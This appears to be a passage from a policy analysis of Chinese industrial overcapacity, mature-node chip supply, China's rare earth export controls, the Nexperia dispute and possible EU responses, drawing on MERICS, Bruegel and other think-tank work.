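The rest of the mechanism still fits the data. Companies that invest less than the year before are still adding capacity, and unsold stocks grew quickly in the first half of 2026. Exports to the EU rose by 17%. China's trade surplus did narrow for the first time in three years, but mainly because energy and AI hardware made imports more expensive.

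### Overcapacity or competitiveness?

Chinese officials and many economists reject the diagnosis. Wang, Yu and Jia (2024) collected their objections in *How Do the West's Concerns About China's Overcapacity Stack Up?*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. The commerce minister, Wang Wentao, called Western accusations about subsidised electric cars "groundless". Lu Feng, an economist at Peking University, pointed out that prices can also fall because companies compete harder or produce on a larger scale. He added that it is hard to say how much spare capacity is normal in industries where technology changes quickly. Robin Xing of Morgan Stanley thought it unfair to credit China's success to subsidies alone when the United States was subsidising its own industries.

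Gunter and his co-authors accept part of this. Goreichy and colleagues write that the problem is that China's exports bring distorted prices into other markets, not that China exports more than it imports. The MERICS comment acknowledges that Germany and Japan also grew through exports, but their unprofitable factories closed. It also notes that Chinese solar manufacturers lost money in 2024 and 2025 despite record exports. Even Chinese officials have complained about companies that produce more without earning more.

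The losses are the best evidence for Gunter's side, since an industry that is merely competitive should make money. But results can differ greatly between companies. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that most Chinese electric car makers lost 10,000 to 30,000 yuan per vehicle, with BYD, a leading exporter, among the few exceptions. An industry can therefore have too many factories even if a leading exporter would do well without the excess.

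### Is there a glut of mature-node chips?

Gunter and his colleagues describe the same forces in chips as in other industries, but the diagnosis is harder to defend for chips. A national investment fund, the "Big Fund", put about $40 billion into the chip industry between 2014 and 2023. Subsidies saved Hua Hong, a large maker of mature-node chips, from bankruptcy, and local governments keep weaker firms alive. American controls on advanced chips also gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic suppliers. Gunter and his colleagues cite a forecast that China will have 39% of the world's mature-node capacity by 2027.

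They expect Europe to feel the effects mainly through products that contain Chinese chips, such as cars and home appliances, so they want trade defences to cover those products too. European makers of car chips face the most direct threat, since they sell up to 30% of their output in China. Chips for windows and air conditioning are easier to replace than those for airbags and brakes, which need long safety tests. The authors are less sure of the overall result, writing that supply will far exceed Chinese demand, but that growing demand could absorb the surplus for a time and that it is unclear where markets will suffer.

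Tim Rühlig of the EU Institute for Security Studies thinks the problem for Europe is instead dependence on China. In *Curbing China's Legacy Chip Clout* (2024), he calculates that by 2030 the EU will need to import at least 8.2 million wafers (the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips) a year. Most will probably come from China, because no other country is building nearly as many mature-node factories. These imports would meet real demand, but China could cut them off.

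Rühlig developed the argument in a longer paper for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. *China's legacy chip buildout* (Rühlig, 2025) cites figures showing that China made only about 22% of the chips it needed in 2022 and 2023. He considers dependence most likely in power MOSFETs, which switch high voltages in cars and electronics, and least likely in microcontrollers, tiny computers that are hard to replace with another manufacturer's.

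Paul Triolo, a consultant and technology analyst, reached a similar view in CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China* (2024). Most new Chinese capacity belongs to foundries, which make chips to their customers' designs. Because they produce to order, they are less likely to build up a surplus than a solar company that makes identical panels. Triolo also cites an unpublished industry study that found Chinese factories would meet only about 90% of domestic demand in 2030, even if every announced plant opened. This contradicts the forecast in *Beyond Overcapacity*, which gives no figure for demand. Rühlig appears to cite the same study, so his paper is not independent confirmation.

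The diagnosis affects what the EU should do. Tariffs make sense against a subsidised surplus. If Europe needs the chips and has too few other suppliers, tariffs would make them scarcer and more expensive. Rühlig would instead spend on research and on new factories in friendly countries, and keep tariffs for narrow cases. Gunter and his co-authors also want to support European chipmakers, so the two sides disagree mostly about trade protection.

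### Full factories, rising prices

How fully China's chip factories, or fabs, are used is a partial test of whether the demand is real. If China had built far too many, some would stand idle, prices would fall and chipmakers would lose money, whereas real demand should keep the fabs full and profitable.

SMIC's own figures appear in the South China Morning Post's *China's top foundry SMIC posts record revenue despite US sanction warning*, in *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*, and on the industry site AnySilicon. Evertiq's *SMIC posts record revenue but warns of overcapacity* gives the company's estimate for the whole industry. The 2026 figures for Hua Hong and the world's largest foundries come from Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). The figure for Chinese carmakers comes from the National Bureau of Statistics of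 China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Third Quarter of 2025*.

| Period | Factories | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | Chip industry, estimated by SMIC | about 70% |
| Third quarter 2024 | SMIC | 90.4% |
| Third quarter 2025 | SMIC | 95.8% |
| Third quarter 2025 | Chinese car industry | 73.3% |
| First half 2026 | World's ten largest foundries, 8-inch wafers | 88% |
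| Second quarter 2026 | SMIC | 93.7% |
| Second quarter 2026 | Hua Hong | nearly 103% |

In late 2024 there was a good case that the chip industry had overcapacity. SMIC considered 85% utilization best for the industry and expected the surplus of mature-node chips to last through 2025. Its own fabs were busy, but a company can fill its fabs by undercutting its rivals, so prices and profits are better evidence than utilization alone. In late 2025 SMIC was short of capacity, yet according to TrendForce it expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 22% to between 18% and 20%. By the second quarter of 2026 the margin had reached 25.3%, and SMIC was selling more wafers at higher prices.

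European trade data fit Rühlig's account better too. A December 2025 column on the news site Zawya reports that EU imports of Chinese integrated circuits rose by 84% in a year while their prices fell by only 6%. For industrial robots, imports rose by 171% and prices fell by 31%. The growth in direct chip imports also runs against the expectation in *Beyond Overcapacity* that Chinese chips would reach Europe mainly inside other products.

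As of 2026, dependence describes the problem with mature-node chips better than overcapacity does. This could change, because the AI boom has also raised demand for ordinary chips, and new fabs may open after the boom cools. SMIC's figures also include some advanced chips. The government created some of the "real" demand itself. According to Triolo, SASAC has told state firms to switch to domestic technology suppliers by 2027.

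### Artificial intelligence

Gunter has published very little on AI. Wendy Chang, Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi wrote MERICS's main reports on Chinese AI. Gunter mostly mentions AI in lists of technologies that Beijing favours, and he draws only a few conclusions about it. In his case study of Alibaba, he argues that the company's 2023 plan to split into six businesses would let its cloud division work on AI and chips for Beijing without the political risks of its media business.

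Zenglein and Gunter name AI as one of several fields in which China might dominate a technology that the rest of the world needs. Beijing could then threaten to withhold that technology, which would make Washington more hesitant to cut China off from chips. Gunter and colleagues write that China might run short of the advanced chips used for AI while making too many simple ones. Gunter and Huotari mention AI only briefly, as a field that receives substantial state funding and in which Huawei coordinates other Chinese companies.

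## How does China use its own export controls, and what should the EU do about them?

China restricts exports too, mostly of raw materials and the technology for processing them. Its strongest position is in rare earths. In *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, Sanderson (2026) reports that China mined about 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025. It also does about 91% of the refining and makes about 94% of the main type of strong magnet, which is used in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons.

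### From two metals to goods made abroad

In August 2023, as American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls tightened, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China produces about 90% of the world's supply. In December 2023 Beijing tightened its controls on graphite, a battery material, and banned the export of technology for making rare earth magnets. That ban falls under a separate list for civilian technology, which allows restrictions on purely economic grounds. *Keeping value chains at home*, a MERICS report by Arcesati, Chimits and Hmaidi (2024), describes this second system as unique to China.

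The controls on seven rare earths followed in April 2025, days after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs. On 9 October 2025 Beijing announced much broader controls, which required licences for five more rare earths, processing equipment and some batteries, and claimed authority over goods made outside China. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, a foreign exporter would need a Chinese licence for a magnet, or a part containing one, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. A magnet made with Chinese technology would also need a licence, even if it contained no Chinese material. An electric motor worth €1,000 would need a licence if it contained €1 of Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat. Under the usual American *de minimis* threshold, the same motor would need a US licence only if it contained more than €250 of controlled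 American parts.

Beijing would in principle refuse licences for exports to foreign armed forces. It would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

Gunter and his colleague Altynay Junusova discussed these rules in an October 2025 MERICS interview, *What you now need to know about China’s expansion of REE export*. Gunter said that China was using its hold over rare earths as the United States had used its hold over chip technology. The new "Chinese persons" rule, for example, required Chinese citizens to get permission before working on rare earths abroad, much as Washington restricts Americans' work on Chinese chips. He said Europe would suffer "collateral damage". Gunter overstated the reach of the 0.1% rule when he said it would capture practically any product containing Chinese rare earths. It covered only certain magnets,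 coating materials and parts. Junusova pointed out that Beijing had not explained how it would enforce the rules abroad.

Most of the October rules never took effect. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the whole package until 10 November 2026. The day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months while trade talks with Washington continued, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China similarly extended its suspension of a ban on selling certain materials to the United States. A ban on dual-use exports to the American military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

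| Start date | Restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | No dual-use exports to the American military | In force |
| December 2024 | Near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
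| October to December 2025 (planned) | Five more rare earths, equipment, technology, batteries and foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

In October 2026 China also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies.

In mid-October 2025, Gunter advised governments and companies in a MERICS briefing, *Rare-earths export controls + Nexperia + Fourth Plenum*, not to expect Beijing to negotiate the new rules away. Beijing suspended them within weeks, but it has not repealed them and can let the suspension lapse in January. European companies therefore still face the threat he described, that Beijing will use licences as leverage over them while they decide how far to de-risk.

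### Why Beijing restricts exports

Arcesati and Gunter's comment *China's multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk* (30 September 2025) attributes the rare earth controls to four motives: retaliation, keeping China's industrial dominance, drawing production into China, and weakening Western arms production. The 2024 MERICS report predates these controls, but its trade data on gallium, germanium and graphite can be used to test the same motives. Sanderson's customs data cover rare earths in 2025.

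The evidence for retaliation is strong, though it comes from a few products. After the 2023 controls took effect, China's exports of raw gallium and germanium to the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped. Its exports to other rich countries recovered to slightly below their earlier level. But Arcesati and colleagues also found no effect on most of the 22 product categories on the gallium, germanium and graphite lists. Graphite exports fell at first but were nearly back to normal for all buyers from March 2024.

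In 2025 the controls also gave Beijing something to bargain with. Arcesati and Gunter write that the controls helped bring Washington into negotiations, in which it loosened restrictions on Nvidia's H20 AI chips. Beijing tried to use them to get the EU to drop its tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but Brussels refused.

China's treatment of the Swedish battery company Northvolt fits the second motive, industrial dominance. From 2020 to 2023 Northvolt could not get artificial graphite from China, while Chinese battery makers building plants in Hungary could. Political tension between China and Sweden may also have contributed. But blocking rivals does not always work. Companies in South Korea, the United States and Estonia were already developing magnet production without China. Beijing dropped a planned ban on exporting solar technology after Chinese companies warned that Western competitors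 had responded by restarting their own production.

Beijing also restricts raw materials more tightly than the products made from them. In 2025 China exported more rare earth magnets than in 2024, but its exports of dysprosium oxide, an ingredient in some of those magnets, fell to zero in May. Electronic components that contain the magnets need no licence. China's tax system also favours domestic magnet makers. According to Sanderson, they can reclaim 13% VAT when they export, which in effect makes their raw materials cheaper than a foreign competitor's. These figures show that China keeps more of the profitable work at home, but not that foreign companies have moved there. Arcesati and Gunter think moving would be risky because a company could then face new Chinese export restrictions or tariffs in other countries.

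The military motive is the hardest to test, because customs data do not show whether a magnet ends up in a car or a missile. Arcesati and Gunter report that supplies to civilian companies improved after the first shock, while Western arms makers still struggled to get licences. That pattern fits both an attempt to weaken NATO and the Chinese commerce ministry's stated aim of preventing the spread of weapons. In the October interview, Gunter warned that China could affect the war in Ukraine by withholding materials from Western arms makers, but he gave no example of a weapon that Ukraine had failed to receive for this reason.

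Sanderson suggests that China may have restricted exports because it is short of some rare earths itself, a motive that Arcesati and Gunter leave out. China imports much of its supply of the heavier ones from Myanmar, where a rebel army seized important mines in late 2024 and put a 20% levy on exports. Shipments to China in March 2025 were 89% lower than a year earlier. Beijing restricted its own exports of these elements the following month. Trump's tariffs explain the timing equally well, and both reasons may have mattered.

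In January 2026 Beijing used its export controls in an openly political dispute, banning dual-use exports to the Japanese military after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said Japan would help defend Taiwan. It later placed 20 Japanese companies under a ban and another 20 on a watch list.

### Why licences deter competitors

Licences give Beijing more control than a ban would. An applicant has to explain who will use the material and for what, so the commerce ministry learns which foreign companies depend on it. Officials can then approve enough to keep a factory running, but no more. Gunter said European customers generally received "just enough" and "just in time", so they could not build up stocks.

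Licences also make it risky to build a competing mine or refinery. A permanent ban would keep prices outside China high and make the investment worthwhile. With licences, Beijing can approve more exports whenever a competitor appears and bring prices down again. Arcesati and Gunter therefore think companies will not enter the market without government help.

Suppose a planned European refinery needs to earn €100 per kilo to cover its costs. The price outside China is €130 when licences are tight, which is 40% of the time, and €70 when they are loose. The refinery can expect to earn an average of €94 per kilo (0.4 × 130 + 0.6 × 70), so nobody builds it.

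Suppose a government guarantees a minimum price of €105 per kilo. The refinery still earns €130 when licences are tight, but it gets €105 the rest of the time. Its average price rises to €115, and investors go ahead. The government tops up the market price by €35 per kilo 60% of the time, which averages €21 per kilo, or €21 million a year for a refinery producing 1,000 tonnes annually. If Beijing kept licences loose all year to ruin the refinery, the refinery would survive, but the government's bill would rise to €35 million.

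Governments already use such guarantees. The United States gave one to MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California. In March 2026 the Australian producer Lynas agreed with a Japanese state agency and a trading company on a minimum price of $110 per kilo for 5,000 tonnes a year of the two main magnet metals.

Tight licences can also attract competitors. Sanderson reports that prices outside China for the seven controlled elements rose dramatically, which encouraged investment. Companies have announced or begun building American factories that could make up to 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2030, compared with current American imports of about 3,000 tonnes. But Washington committed almost $3 billion to rare earth companies in 2025 and 2026, so this doesn't show that the market can manage alone. Beijing can also push prices down without changing its licences. It raised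 its production quotas in 2023 and 2024, which squeezed competing projects abroad.

### What Europe could do

Arcesati and Gunter want the EU to start by quickly implementing the Critical Raw Materials Act, a 2024 law meant to diversify the EU's supplies. The EU could also subsidise new producers, or use quotas to make European companies buy a fixed share of their rare earths outside China. Governments could act as buyers of last resort, promising to buy a producer's output at a set price if nobody else will. Arcesati and Gunter admit that taxpayers, companies and consumers would pay for these measures. They argue that doing nothing would cost far more, but give no figures for either.

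Arcesati and Gunter don't trust concessions or the export control dialogue that the EU and China agreed to strengthen in July 2025, because both would leave European industry dependent on Beijing's goodwill. Jens Eskelund, the president of the European Chamber, is more hopeful about negotiation. In MERICS's *How can the EU navigate China’s rare earths export controls*, a collection of experts' proposals, he recommends a general licence covering repeated shipments of the same part to the same user, ideally for three years. This would spare companies a lot of paperwork and delay, but they would still depend on Beijing to renew the licence, which is the risk that worries Arcesati and Gunter.

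In the October interview, Gunter added that China could undermine any new European supply chain unless the EU could credibly threaten to retaliate. The possible threats he named were European export controls and the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law that allows trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to influence EU policy. He also wanted Europe to spend some of its rearmament money on secure supplies.

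Arcesati later argued against using export controls in this way. Controls should protect security, she writes in *Avoiding a race to the bottom*, and trading them for economic favours would weaken them. If the EU restricted chip machines to get rare earths, for example, Beijing would ask for those machines in return for lifting its own controls. Another problem is that national governments issue the licences, and their policies differ. The value of French dual-use licences for China doubled between 2022 and 2024, while German licensed exports fell. She would instead threaten to restrict China's access to the European market through duties, quotas and import licences, over which Brussels has strong powers.

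The weakness of her plan is that it would work slowly. In the MERICS collection, Francesca Ghiretti of RAND Europe points out that a factory stops as soon as a key part runs out, whereas tariffs take time to hurt and often harm the country that imposes them. Restricting market access is still the more realistic threat, because the EU can do it without agreement among 27 licensing authorities. But China could withdraw any concessions the EU won as easily as those Arcesati and Gunter warned against, so Europe would need to build its own supply while they lasted.

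### The Nexperia dispute

Europe had little coordination in place when China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips in autumn 2025. Carmakers could not quickly switch to substitutes because these need safety certification. According to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025), Nexperia meets about 40% of the European car industry's needs. It makes many of its wafers in Hamburg but sends most of its chips to China for cutting, packaging or testing, largely at a plant in Dongguan.

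On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. This covered Nexperia, whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the list. The next day the Dutch government used a Cold War-era law to take control of Nexperia, saying it wanted to keep vital technology and production in Europe. A Dutch court then removed the chief executive, citing evidence that he planned to move production, intellectual property and money to China. The government denied acting under American pressure. But Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that replacing the chief executive might help it win an exemption from the American rules.

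On 4 October China stopped exports from Dongguan, and by late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning of factory closures. The breakthrough came when Trump and Xi met and Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year. China lifted the export ban on 9 November, and ten days later the Dutch government suspended its control of the company. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that trade commissioner Šefčovič took part in talks with both governments, but the deal between the US and China did most to end the crisis. The Netherlands had started the intervention under its own law, and car factories elsewhere in Europe had faced the consequences.

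In MERICS's October briefing, Junusova, not Gunter, saw the case as a signal to Beijing that owning most of a European company no longer guarantees control of it. Events since then suggest that European control of the headquarters does not extend to the supply chain. In September 2026 Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reported that the Chinese business had found its own way to keep producing and had restarted the Dongguan plant. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain. In November Nexperia's interim chief executive said that the two halves of the company could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could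 still reunite with China operations* (2026).

### The EU's response

In December 2025 the Netherlands asked the European Commission to build secure supply into its forthcoming industrial laws. *Nexperia update and next steps* (Council of the European Union, 2025), which contained the request, proposed no specific measure. At the time, the EU could coordinate national reviews of foreign investment, but could not make a binding decision on a takeover like Wingtech's.

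The EU's main chip law, the European Chips Act of 2023, has disappointed. It aimed to raise Europe's share of world production of advanced chips to 20% by 2030, with €43 billion of public investment. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) puts approved state aid at only €13.75 billion. Intel cancelled the largest flagship project, a factory in Magdeburg, in July 2025. The law also focused on new and advanced production, although European industry mostly needs simpler chips.

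The Commission planned to propose a successor, Chips Act 2.0, on 27 May 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said it would aim to bring the design and production of both AI chips and mature-node chips to Europe. Bruegel considers self-sufficiency unrealistic and cites the Nexperia case, in which a wafer factory in Hamburg did not help carmakers because the packaging plant was in Dongguan. It recommends that Europe protect and develop technologies that others cannot do without, such as ASML's machines, which would give Europe a credible way to retaliate. This recommendation is closer to Gunter's position on export controls than to Arcesati's.

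Export licensing would have to change for such a threat to work. The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, but national governments issue the licences, so Beijing or Washington can pressure them one at a time. Full control from Brussels would be difficult, because national authorities have the intelligence and know the companies. Bruegel suggests a compromise in which national authorities would keep the final decision but share information, consult one another and receive the Commission's opinion on cases that affect several countries.
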